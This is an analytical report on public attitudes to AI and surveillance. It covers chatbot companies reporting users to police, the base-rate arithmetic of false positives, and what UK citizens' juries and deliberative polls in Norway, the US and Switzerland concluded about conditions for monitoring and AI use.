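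Many respondents didn't know who could see their chatbot conversations. DuckDuckGo listed six facts about chatbot privacy, including that employees of AI companies can review chats and that employers can access work accounts, and 43% of respondents had not known any of them. Only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement could obtain chats by subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* reports that in early 2026 a US federal judge let prosecutors have a fraud defendant's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, although he had used them to prepare for talks with his lawyers. Federal agents had obtained the transcripts by seizing his devices, not from Anthropic.

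DuckDuckGo says that people like AI companies' practices less the more they know about them. Its survey found that 58% were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations to train AI, but this is weak evidence for the claim because the survey did not compare people's opinions before and after they learned about the practice. People who are uncomfortable with training may also still accept safety monitoring. The results on trust are more relevant. Only 14% mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, and 12% trusted the US government. People who trust neither have no obvious reason to welcome companies passing their conversations to the government.

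### Reporting too much and reporting too little

In 2025, OpenAI disclosed in a long blog post about mental health that its staff reviewed some conversations and might refer users to the police. Al-Sibai collected the angry responses in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Some critics feared that armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse. Others expected function creep, since a company that reports threats could come under pressure to report much else. A public defender worried about lawyers, who often have to write about crimes. Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would deal with hoaxers who impersonated someone and typed threats so that police would go to that person's home.

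The disclosure was in tension with a recent call by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for ChatGPT conversations to have the kind of privacy people expect from a therapist, lawyer or doctor, though even these professions allow exceptions. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech group, thought the policy was a predictable response to lawsuits and press campaigns that had blamed OpenAI for the actions of unwell users. The reactions Al-Sibai gathered came mostly from people posting online, so they show which objections people raised but not how widely the public shared them.

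A few months later, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's software had flagged the account of the person police identified as the shooter, and its staff had investigated and banned the account in June 2025. They had considered telling the police but decided against it because they found no evidence of imminent planning.

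The monitoring had identified the right person, and the failure came in deciding whom to tell. Within weeks, OpenAI said that under policy changes it had since made, it would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued the company in California in September, alleging that it had failed to warn the police.

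CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on technology, argues that AI companies should not set their own thresholds. Banks have a legal duty to report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals must act when a patient poses a serious threat, but AI companies had no comparable duty. The comparison with doctors is useful but imperfect, because a doctor knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while a reviewer at an AI company has only the text and may be unable to tell a threat from fiction.

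Polling after the shooting offers some support for mandatory reporting. In a survey of its own subscribers, The Logic (2026), a Canadian business news site, found that 77% would require chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence to the authorities. Nearly all of them also had reservations about trusting these companies with their privacy. The site's subscribers are not a representative sample of the public, and they were asked two months after a local shooting in which a report might have saved lives. The two answers are consistent, since people who don't trust companies to decide for themselves may want a legal duty to report.

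Canadians already held both views before the shooting, at least about young people. *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026), also from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reports a representative survey of 1,454 people in late 2025. About 79% were concerned about privacy and data collection when young people used chatbots, and 80% wanted limits on data. Yet 56% held AI companies primarily responsible if young people came to harm, compared with 12% who blamed parents. The survey did not ask people to choose between privacy and safety, although a company that collects less data will find it harder to notice that a user is in danger or is dangerous.

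In the US, a separate dispute in 2026 between Anthropic and the Department of War raised the question of AI-assisted mass surveillance by the government. Morning Consult's poll on that dispute found bipartisan opposition to warrantless surveillance, though opponents may still accept surveillance with a warrant. Chatbot companies need no warrant to scan their own users' messages, so the poll offers little evidence of how the public sees that monitoring.

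### A hundred plotters among a billion users

The share of flagged people who are innocent depends heavily on how rare the guilty are. If 100 of a chatbot's billion users are plotting an attack, a detector that catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else will flag 90 plotters and about a million innocent people.

The detector correctly flags 90 plotters, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,900 users, or about a million people. Only about one alert in 11,000 is right. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each alert, checking them all would take more than 80 people working full-time for a year.

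In general, if a share p of users are plotters, and the detector flags a share s of plotters and a share f of everyone else, then

share of alerts that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is one in ten million, so the people wrongly flagged will far outnumber the real plotters unless f is tiny. The table shows what happens when the company improves the detector or adds human review, assuming each review keeps 90% of the real plotters and clears 99% of the people wrongly flagged.

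| System | Plotters flagged | Plotters missed | Others flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 90 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Detector catches 99% of plotters | 99 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Original detector and one review | 81 | 19 | 10,000 | 1 in 124 |
| Original detector and two reviews | 73 | 27 | 100 | About 2 in 5 |

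Catching more plotters barely changes the odds that an alert is right. Reducing false positives helps far more, but even a tenfold reduction leaves 100,000 innocent people flagged. A chatbot detector that matched the rate of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, about three false alerts per million faces, would still flag 3,000 innocent users. Judging intentions from text is also much harder than comparing two photographs. For half its alerts to be right, the original detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11 million innocent users.

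Human review makes the biggest difference, but it also misses more plotters. The two-review result is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, when a frightening short story that fools one reviewer may well fool the next. If repeated scanning flags a different 0.1% of innocent users each month, about 12 million of them would come under suspicion within a year. The same arithmetic applies to any search for a few dangerous people in a large population, including checks on the customers of cloud companies.

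A false positive does more harm the further it is escalated. A reviewer who reads and dismisses a chat has invaded the user's privacy, but the user will probably never know. A police referral can have much more serious consequences. Rijo describes the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

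According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, a Florida woman faces a felony charge after Anthropic reported her to the police over violent ideas she had described to Claude. In the hypothetical example, every user either is or isn't a plotter, but real users may be angry, fantasising or undecided. A report made early enough to prevent violence will often concern someone who has not yet decided to commit it. Even after an investigation, it may be impossible to say whether the report was a false positive.

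The Tumbler Ridge case shows why a company might accept more false positives. But no one can fairly judge a lower bar for referrals without knowing how many other banned users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing the number of accounts it bans.

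## The conditions citizens' juries set for monitoring

OpenAI sets its own threshold for reporting a user to the police. In three UK exercises in 2020 and 2021, by contrast, members of the public said what rules they thought monitoring should follow. The exercises covered contact-tracing apps, the wider use of data in the pandemic, and biometric technologies, which identify people by features such as their face, voice or fingerprints. Only the exercise on pandemic data was called a "citizens' jury", but the other two worked in much the same way.

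The Ada Lovelace Institute helped to organise all three. This makes the results easier to compare, but it also means that one organisation with its own opinions about the technologies had a large say in the questions and witnesses.

### The Lockdown Debate

The Lockdown Debate took place online over three weeks in May and June 2020, while the government was testing a contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight. The institute ran it with the social research organisation Traverse, the public participation specialist Involve and the consultation website provider Bang the Table. They asked 28 people under what circumstances technology such as the app would be appropriate.

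*Leaving Lockdown Public Debate* (2020) reports that the organisers paid for the debate themselves and recruited through their own contacts. They advertised through mutual aid groups and community organisations in Kent and the London borough of Camden, and paid each participant £120. They invited 31 of the 54 people who expressed interest, choosing for variety. The final group had slightly too many women and too few of the youngest and oldest adults. Everyone in it was already online, which was a weakness in a debate about an app, although participants did raise the problem of people without smartphones.

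Each participant spent about ten hours on the debate, mostly working in small groups or questioning five specialists, including an Oxford ethicist, experts on patient data and data policy, and the institute's director. The organisers worked independently of the government, so they could share everything they knew, but they knew only what was already public about the app.

The Ada Lovelace Institute reports four conditions for trusting the app. The government should publish evidence that it worked, and independent reviewers should assess the app. Users should know what data it held, who could see it, why, and for how long. The system should also support people disadvantaged by the virus or the app itself. Many participants thought that using the app should be voluntary but that people had a strong responsibility to use it. They suggested time limits such as 60 days, and one wanted a guarantee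 that society could "reverse the car" and recover its freedoms afterwards.

The organisers, not the participants, drew up the ten-point checklist in the same report. The institute had also recommended one of the items, a Group of Advisors on Technology in Emergencies, in a separate report.

At the end, 13 of the 24 participants who answered said they felt poorly informed about the app, compared with nine at the start, although people usually leave a deliberation feeling better informed. The organisers think this was because participants had learned that nobody could answer many of their questions, including whether the Isle of Wight trial had worked. That experience probably contributed to the participants' demand for published evidence.

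Halfway through the deliberation, the press revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had travelled to Durham during lockdown. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *A rapid online deliberation on COVID-19 technologies* (2020), participants had begun with a strong sense of solidarity, and the story substantially undermined their trust in public institutions. A group that met a month earlier might have cared less about independent review. But there will probably be a scandal about the people in charge of any monitoring system that lasts long enough, so it is useful to know what people ask for just after one.

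### The juries on pandemic data

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The rule of trust* (2022) describes the method and results of two citizens' juries that the institute held in July 2021 with the University of Edinburgh and the Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law, a legal research centre. A research agency helped recruit 50 people who reflected the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity and region, with extra places for people who said they were clinically vulnerable to COVID-19. Each jury of 25 met on Zoom for two and a half hours a day over four days.

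The jurors considered how to govern data-driven technologies well and which uses of them are proportionate in a pandemic. Both juries examined vaccine passports, defined as any proof of vaccination that people must show to travel or enter a place. A speaker from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argued for them, and one from the medical privacy group MedConfidential argued against them. One jury also examined QCovid, an algorithm that estimated how vulnerable a patient was to the virus. The other examined a plan to gather records from England's GP surgeries in a central system for research and health planning.

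Vaccine passports divided the jurors more than the other technologies did. Some would not accept them in any circumstances. Others saw them as a way back to normal life, provided that the government made clear where people would need them, reviewed the scheme regularly and kept the records out of other scoring systems. Many thought passports unnecessary in supermarkets, where people have little contact with each other.

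QCovid was less contentious. Jurors liked the idea of directing vaccines to those most at risk, but they wanted people to have discretion over the algorithm's decisions and its use to be confined to medicine. They also thought the central store of GP records would greatly benefit research. In return, they wanted active consent from patients and a public register of the companies using the data.

*The rule of trust* contains no vote counts. It uses "some jurors" for views that did not dominate and "jurors felt" for prominent or widely shared ones, so a reader can't tell whether five people or twenty rejected vaccine passports. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that percentages misrepresent deliberation. That is reasonable for remarks made during a discussion, but a final vote would have taken only minutes, and the Australian workshops on COVIDSafe were more informative because they ended with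 one.

The institute drew up seven principles from the jury transcripts: transparency, accountability, equity, personal freedom, proportionate and time-limited use, planning for emergencies, and trustworthiness. Transparency, accountability and equity also appear on a "wheel of good governance" that an academic adviser to the project had presented to jurors, so it is hard to know how much jurors would have stressed them otherwise. The wheel did not mention time limits, and jurors had concrete reasons for wanting them. One preferred a paper vaccination card to a digital passport because a card would serve one purpose and "they can't use your data for anything else".

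### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

The Citizens' Biometrics Council, which ran from February to October 2020, came closest to the subject of police monitoring. *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) reports that a market research agency recruited two groups of 30, one from the Bristol area and one from the Manchester area. The agency selected them for variety in characteristics including ethnicity, disability, social background and attitudes to data. The pandemic interrupted the workshops in March, and some members dropped out. The organisers found replacements and finished online, with 50 people attending most of the sessions.

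Peppin gives the length as 60 hours, which is probably the total for both groups' workshops, because the original plan was three weekends (about 36 hours) per group. Even 30 hours per group would be three times as long as the Lockdown Debate or the juries on pandemic data.

The institute also held separate workshops for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people, with seven to twelve in each. These groups suggested topics before the Council started and commented on its findings afterwards. Even so, LGBTQI+ participants noticed that the Council had talked much more about race than about prejudice against gay and transgender people.

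The Council considered what is or isn't OK in the use of biometric technologies, a question its members devised themselves, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023). The members heard from 14 speakers, including a Metropolitan Police strategist, the campaign group Big Brother Watch, technology companies, and current and former regulators.

Small groups of members wrote the 30 recommendations, which did not represent a consensus. Peppin printed them in the members' own words, including the contradictions. The largest set called for a law on biometrics and an independent body to enforce it. One recommendation would have this body license each use after considering what data an organisation wanted and why. Another would allow prison sentences and put an accountable "Biometrics Officer" in every company that used the technology. Members also wanted gyms and banks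 to delete a customer's data when the customer left.

Members disagreed about policing. One recommendation was to accept cameras on crowds outside a railway station but not body-worn cameras, because of their effect on Black people and other minorities. Some members thought public safety should always come before individual rights. Others noticed how much depends on the watchlist. One member, when told that the police observed only people on their list, replied that "you could have anything on the list" and wondered whether attending an Extinction Rebellion climate protest would be enough.

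They also disagreed about accuracy. One recommendation called for 99% accuracy for police uses and at least 95% for others, while another required 100%. No system can be guaranteed to make no mistakes, so the second amounts to a ban, whether or not that was intended. The effect of the 99% threshold depends on what it measures. If it allowed false alerts for 1% of the faces scanned, police in England and Wales could have wrongly flagged 46,000 of the 4.6 million faces they scanned in 2024. If it required 99% of alerts to be right, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras would already pass, with ten false alerts out of 2,077. Yet eight of those ten people were Black, which is the kind of outcome members most wanted to prevent.

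Some speakers asked the members to imagine a perfectly accurate system, which would make surveillance more powerful. Most members thought such a system would need safeguards just as much as a flawed one.

### Six conditions that recur

In a survey by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, 63% of people were comfortable with police using facial recognition, rising to 78% for finding missing people. These figures show that purpose matters, as the Home Office survey did in more detail. But neither percentage tells a government what it would have to do to keep the support of those people, or to win over the rest. The juries help with this, because six conditions appeared in some form in all three exercises:

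| Condition | Lockdown Debate | Juries on pandemic data | Biometrics Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the system works | Publish results from trials and other countries | Measure the effects and involve the public in evaluation | Test thoroughly before use |
| Independent review | Ethics committee free of government control | Body that includes members of the public | Single body with power to license and punish |
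| Limits on purpose and storage | Minimum data, with a time limit | No extension beyond the pandemic | Deletion when a customer leaves, and no sharing between companies |
| Redress | Right to see and reject how the system classifies you | Legal duties on government and correction of errors | A way to challenge results, and compensation |
| Protection of groups at risk | Help with isolating, and no profiling | No "two-tiered society", and non-digital alternatives | Removal of racial bias before use |
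| Choice | Voluntary app | Control over personal data | Opt-in for commercial uses |

Participants wanted evidence partly because they had seen technology fail. One juror never got an alert from the contact-tracing app after a next-door neighbour caught COVID-19, and wondered how good the app was. People in the Lockdown Debate also asked whether the money might have done more good elsewhere, so they wanted a cost-benefit analysis as well as accuracy figures.

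Participants wanted independent review because they distrusted those in charge, and the phrase "who watches the watchers" came up repeatedly in the Council. But the exercises differed on how much power reviewers should have. The Lockdown Debate participants imagined a committee that would assess and advise. The power to stop a launch came from the organisers, who included it in their checklist. The participants' closest proposal to that was the Council's licensing scheme, under which an organisation could not start without a licence.

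Council members wanted redress to include more than compensation. They wanted "a way of challenging false results" and trained staff who could explain what had gone wrong, because they thought an apology for getting the wrong person would not be enough. The jurors were more concerned with holding governments to account. They thought legal duties would let Parliament and the public challenge ministers, and would stop ministers from shifting blame onto individuals or businesses.

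Participants drew most heavily on their own lives when they argued for protecting particular groups. A juror who could work from home admitted that a taxi driver or shop worker might have good reason to avoid the app and asked, "how would I put food on the table?" In the Council, a young Black man feared that facial recognition would reinforce the way that "people like me get stopped for no reason". Another member has an illness that alters his fingerprints and can paralyse part of his face, so he can't rely on a phone to recognise either. The first two objections, which a poll about privacy could easily miss, concern what happens after the software produces a result, when someone must stay at home or talk to a police officer.

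Choice was the hardest condition to apply. Council members said that an opt-out means little if people who use it face a longer queue or cannot enter. They also saw that criminals would be the first to opt out of police cameras. Some therefore suggested that broad public approval could replace individual consent where health or safety was at stake, as long as the use was proportionate and had enough oversight. A person who objects to a police camera would then have only the other five conditions for protection.

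### Red lines and refusals

None of the three groups rejected a technology outright, although some members did, including the jurors who refused vaccine passports. One of the Council's recommendations was that nobody should roll out biometrics on a large scale until laws were in place. In 2020, that pause would have stopped the expansion of police facial recognition.

The questions made outright rejection less likely, because asking under what circumstances an app is appropriate, or what good governance looks like, invites a list of conditions. According to the institute's June 2020 article, the Lockdown Debate asked what would help build public confidence in such technologies, which leaves even less room to say that the public should not have confidence in them. The Council's question, "what is or isn't OK", was more open, and the fact that the members chose it counts in the Council's favour.

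The juries on pandemic data set three red lines: technologies should not create a two-tier society, emergency measures should not outlast the emergency, and technologies should not "surveil, influence, profile or predict the behaviour of individuals". Taken literally, the last one would rule out most of the monitoring systems in use today, including live facial recognition and the scanning of chatbot conversations. The institute explains it more narrowly, saying that jurors objected to the use of technology to steer people for an illegitimate purpose and against their will. The red line does not show that jurors opposed all monitoring, since they had been discussing health data and had welcomed an algorithm that sorted patients by risk.

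All three exercises also left the conditions unranked. Their reports therefore don't show whether participants would accept the monitoring if a government published its evidence and limited storage but refused independent review. A conjoint experiment could test how much support each condition adds, after the juries tell researchers which conditions to test.

### How much the organisers shaped the results

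Kennedy, Steedman and Jones examine this problem in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication* (2022), using a one-day jury of 12 people that they ran in 2019. Two of them served as expert witnesses and the third as facilitator. The jurors first listed what would make them trust data-driven systems, such as transparency and personal control. Kennedy then described five benefits and five risks, ending with the danger that people defer to software because it seems objective.

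Most of the questions that followed were about that last risk. The jurors added six criteria to their list, including a demand for human oversight and three others that came directly from this risk. None of the six made the jury's top five at the end of the morning, but "human fail-safes" was in the final five that afternoon. Although Kennedy had tried to be balanced, her choice of one topic out of ten changed the verdict.

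The same could have happened in any of the exercises run by the Ada Lovelace Institute. Council members learned from the organisers' evidence that facial recognition was less accurate for some ethnic groups, and then made bias one of their main concerns. That doesn't make the concern mistaken. Few respondents to the Home Office survey worried about bias, but they had not seen the ministry's test results, so the Council may have been better informed.

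Kennedy and colleagues reply that every method shapes its findings, including surveys through their wording, and that researchers should be open about their own influence. They do not conclude that researchers should give up juries. Their jury also shows what the method can add. In an earlier survey they ran, the present system, in which companies control data under their terms of service, was by far the least popular of several options. The jurors ranked it third out of five after discussing how difficult the alternatives would be to introduce.

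Another concern is that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which sponsored the Council, had an interest in the jury being worried about facial recognition. It had called for a moratorium on the technology in 2019, before it set up the Council. In one set of slides, it listed the Council among its activities alongside "Advocating voluntary pause on further deployments".

Several facts suggest that the institute did not steer the Council far towards its own policy. A Metropolitan Police officer and a biometrics company executive sat on the group that advised on the Council's evidence, and an outside consultancy evaluated the process. Peppin also printed the recommendations in full, so readers can check his interpretation against them. Only one recommendation resembles the institute's moratorium, and Peppin writes that members wanted something more than sweeping bans.

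The institute responds to concerns about the small number of participants by saying it aims for a diversity of experience. That is a fair answer as long as nobody uses a jury to claim majority support. It is weaker for the Lockdown Debate, whose organisers chose participants from 54 volunteers they had reached through their own networks. All three exercises reached similar conditions with different participants, which is some reassurance, but it would be more convincing if a different organisation had run one of them.

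### What governments and regulators did

In June 2020, soon after the Lockdown Debate ended, the UK government abandoned its centralised app and adopted Apple and Google's decentralised design. The change left officials with less data, but it also solved a technical problem with iPhones. There is no sign that the debate influenced the decision.

The juries on pandemic data had just as little visible effect. The government had delayed the plan for GP records in June 2021, before the jurors met, after an outcry from doctors, patients and campaigners. In December 2021 it announced that people would need a COVID pass to enter nightclubs and other crowded or large venues in England. This went against the jurors who opposed passports in all circumstances, but it was closer to what others had asked for, which was a short list of places that left out supermarkets.

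The Biometrics Council had the clearest influence, which was on the ICO, a regulator. In November 2022 the ICO asked members to comment on its planned guidance on biometric data. Thirty of the original 50 took part in three online workshops, and many were pleased to find their earlier concerns about fairness, consent and transparency reflected in the proposals. Because members volunteered to return, the group may have over-represented those who found the first round worthwhile.

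They were much less impressed by the ICO's powers. "Whether they really have the teeth is questionable," said one, and others thought a very large company would treat a fine of a few million pounds as a business cost. When the organisers asked whether specific rules or general guidance mattered more, 25 of 29 chose rules. The ICO published its draft guidance in August 2023 and credited the Council with helping to frame it, but the ICO had no power to pass the law that many members wanted.

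Ministers were slower to act, announcing their plans for police facial recognition in November 2026. By then, police forces had spent more than five years expanding a technology that one of the Council's recommendations would have held back until the law was ready. The plans would meet several of the Council's conditions, including a specific law, independent tests for bias and a watchdog. But the watchdog would have to ask a court to stop a police force that broke the rules, whereas the Council's proposed licensing body could have refused permission at the start.

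## How deliberation changes opinion about AI

The organisers of the UK juries wanted to learn what conditions people would set for monitoring, not to measure how far discussion changed their minds. After discussion, support rose in a Norwegian Deliberative Poll on AI that would help officials make decisions about people, but fell in a US experiment on police facial recognition.

### AI in Norwegian public services

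Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, asked Norwegians about three kinds of decision:

- **Refugee placement:** which municipality a refugee should settle in.
- **Welfare-to-work:** which people on sick leave the welfare agency should invite to a meeting about returning to work. AI would predict how long each person was likely to be off sick.
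- **Parole:** which prisoners to release early. Some other countries already use software that predicts reoffending.

Norwegian officials made all of these decisions without AI at the time. According to Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI*, the researchers drew people for the poll at random from the national population register, and 207 took part in one of two online events in June and September 2022. AI was the topic for 118 of them, and the other 89, the comparison group, discussed capturing and storing carbon dioxide. Both groups received briefing material on their own topic, talked in small groups with an automated moderator and put questions to experts. After five hours they repeated the survey they had taken beforehand. Because both groups had the same kind of day, a general effect of hours of civil discussion can't explain the difference between the groups.

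The table gives average support on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly). The figures come from the paper's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024). The effect is the AI group's change minus the comparison group's change, calculated before rounding.

| Use of AI | AI group, before and after | Comparison group, before and after | Effect |
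|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee placement | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Welfare-to-work | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | +0.97 |

These effects are large, since a point on this scale is the distance between "neither oppose nor support" and "support somewhat". The researchers' own regression gives slightly higher estimates, from 0.85 to 1.00, but each has a margin of error of about half a point or a little more, so the differences between the three effects are too small to mean much. Parole remained the least popular use, although average opinion moved from mild opposition to mild support.

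Few participants can have expected an algorithm to decide on their own parole or where to settle them as refugees, but most working people could need sick leave. Support for using AI in sick-leave cases rose by nearly as much, which is some evidence that participants became more willing to have AI judge them, not only other people. But the stakes were low, because the decision was about an invitation to a meeting. The question also did not specify whether an official would check the software's choice, so some supporters may have assumed that one would.

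### Police facial recognition in the US

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, mainly studied whether a chatbot could prepare people for a better discussion. They put 1,173 people in the US into groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies, which included police use of live facial recognition in public.

Participants read a short neutral briefing and gave their opinion. They then spent seven minutes watching an unrelated video, writing about their own views or talking to a chatbot that questioned their reasoning without taking a side. Finally, they discussed the policy by text and gave their opinion again.

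People who discussed live facial recognition had moved an average of 0.34 points towards opposing it by the end, on a 7-point scale. They moved in the same direction however they had prepared, so the chatbot is unlikely to have caused the shift. One participant called live scanning of the public "too wide a dragnet" and preferred searches after a crime, backed by a warrant. Respondents to the Home Office survey in England and Wales were also more willing to accept retrospective searches than live cameras.

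This is weaker evidence than the Norwegian result, because the study had no control group that skipped the discussion and it recruited participants through an online platform. Still, the shift was much too large to be sampling error, and it gives good reason to doubt that people always come to like AI once they learn about it.

The purpose of the software may explain why opinion moved in opposite directions in the two studies. AI would help officials handle the existing cases of refugees and patients on sick leave, while live facial recognition checks people who have no case with the authorities. Based on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, we would expect more objections to facial recognition. But the studies also differed in country, year, length and format, so this explanation is a guess until someone asks the same participants about both uses.

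### The Colorado AI Act

A person can become more willing to be judged by software and also more eager to have someone inspect it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's Deliberative Poll of October 2025, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, dealt directly with oversight. It covered the Colorado AI Act, a state law on software that makes or informs decisions about people, as opposed to chatbots. The lab brought together 202 participants from across the US and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67.

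Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the duties in Colorado's original AI law. Both the developers of an AI system and the companies using it had to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". A company using a high-risk system, such as a landlord choosing tenants with software, also needed a risk management policy and a detailed impact assessment. It had to tell people before using AI for an important decision about them, explain what the system was for and inform them of their right to opt out of profiling. Afterwards, it had to explain how the decision was made.

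According to the lab's summary, participants discussed AI at work, in healthcare and in housing, along with consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of developers and users. The summary leaves the results to a separate final report and doesn't show which duties gained or lost support, so on its own it isn't evidence that deliberation strengthened or weakened the demand for oversight.

The size of the groups limits what the poll could detect. If opinion split evenly, a simple comparison of the national participants with their control group would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and the same comparison for Colorado would have a margin of about 18. Using each person's earlier answers makes the comparison more precise, but a small shift among the Coloradans would still be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

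Colorado has since narrowed the law, so the participants judged a stricter version than the one due to take effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Member Comparison Final CAIA Revisions* (2026), the revision delays the start date to January 2027 and gives companies 60 days to correct a violation.

### The Swiss assembly

A citizens' assembly works much like a citizens' jury but is usually larger. The assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland met for four days over two weekends in November 2025. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva and described the method and results in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

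The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, and 734 people completed a survey. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers then used a weighted draw to select 40 participants with a balance of ages, sexes, education levels and political views. The participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, settling some disagreements by vote.

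On privacy, the assembly asked for legislation and an independent body to audit whether companies and individuals using AI met ethical standards. It also wanted data protection taught from childhood onwards, and it proposed that authors be able to refuse to let AI use their work.

Participants' strongest words on human control are in the preamble, which grew out of remarks they made at the end. Their slogan was "AI, good servant, bad master". They did not want AI to make decisions in their place and called for limits on its power to decide on its own. They also wanted everyone to remain free not to use it.

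None of the 20 proposals was about surveillance, which is surprising because 69% of the survey respondents considered AI a serious threat to privacy and data security. The assembly seems to have thought of privacy mainly as a matter of how companies and users handle data. Its only proposal involving the police would give them and other members of a federal task force more resources to fight cybercrime, which might well lead to more monitoring.

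Participants wanted AI audited and kept from deciding on its own, but the 39 who filled in an exit survey also reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. The change was statistically significant, though there was no comparison group.

### Acceptance and conditions together

These exercises show a movement towards accepting AI, with conditions attached. The evidence that deliberation increased acceptance is much better than the evidence that it led people to set conditions. In Norway, researchers measured acceptance before and after deliberation and had a comparison group. The Swiss assembly's conditions were recorded only in a final list, and 70% of the people surveyed beforehand already wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly. Participants may already have held those demands and only added detail to them during the assembly.

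The format also affects the results, as it did in the UK juries. A poll that asks how strongly people support a use of AI can show support rising, while an assembly asked for proposals will produce recommendations rather than a measure of support.

People also set conditions on AI in consultations that have no random sample or weekend of briefings. California's online consultation on AI was open to every resident. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. To test whether deliberation creates such demands, researchers would have to measure them beforehand, as the Colorado poll was designed to do.

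### Knowledge or discussion

In the Norwegian poll, self-rated knowledge rose along with support. On a five-point scale, people who discussed AI rated their knowledge about 0.4 points higher than the other group did for AI in general, and about 0.5 points higher for both refugee placement and sick leave. Support rose just as much for parole, but the survey had no question about knowledge on that topic.

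These were people's own ratings, which can mislead. In the US experiment, participants who had to write down what they knew and didn't know about a policy rated their understanding lower than those who had watched a video, presumably because they had noticed gaps in their knowledge. Someone who feels better informed after a day with experts may have learned a lot or may only have become more comfortable with the subject.

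Other Norwegian research suggests the same but is not conclusive. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a page from fAIrgov, the research project behind the poll, reports that the public's knowledge of AI and support for using it have risen together over the years. Public administrators say they know more about AI than citizens do and are keener on it, though they may also like it because it would save them work.

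Everyone who discussed AI in the Norwegian poll received the briefing, took part in group discussion and had access to the experts, so the poll can't show which of these changed their minds. The US experiment separates them a little better because participants first gave their opinions after reading the briefing. Their later move against facial recognition must have come from something else, such as hearing other people's arguments or having time to think.

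The timing of the changes suggests that thinking alone accounts for some of them. Across all three policies, 30% of those who talked to the chatbot changed their answer before the group discussion, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. The video had nothing to do with the policy, so the 17% indicates how often people change an answer for no particular reason. The video group then changed more during the discussion, and by the end the average shift was about the same however people had prepared. Li and colleagues also cite earlier research on citizens' juries in which opinions changed more while people gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussion.

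To separate the effects of briefing and discussion, a study would need to give some people only the briefing, some only the discussion, some both and some neither. Current evidence suggests that knowledge and discussion can each change opinion about AI, but not consistently in one direction.

### Who takes part and who briefs them

Fewer than 1% of the 24,001 people in the Norwegian sample took part. Participants resembled the rest in sex and income, but 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of the full sample, and people over 70 were under-represented. The researchers reweighted the results by age, sex and county and found almost no difference, but they did not reweight by education, where the imbalance was greatest.

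In Switzerland, the survey respondents who volunteered to attend were more educated and less right-wing than respondents as a whole. The weighted draw only partly corrected the political imbalance. About 8% of the final group placed themselves on the right, compared with 7% of the volunteers and 11% of the survey respondents. A draw also cannot correct for volunteers being unusually willing to spend four days talking about AI.

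One-sided briefings are a bigger worry, because a control group can't correct for them. If the experts leave out the best argument against a system, support will rise among the people they brief but not in the control group, and the rise will look like the effect of being informed. A single argument has changed opinion sharply on other topics. Bzdek (2026), in *Can deliberation save democracy?*, reports that at America in One Room in 2019, Democrats' support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21% after they considered the cost.

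Marcel Salathé, co-director of the centre that organised the Swiss assembly, gave the opening lecture and spoke again on the second day. In one of its proposals, the assembly called for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL and Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped to build, as examples. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people new to the subject can judge whether a speaker is courteous and open to questions far more easily than whether another speaker would have given a different account.

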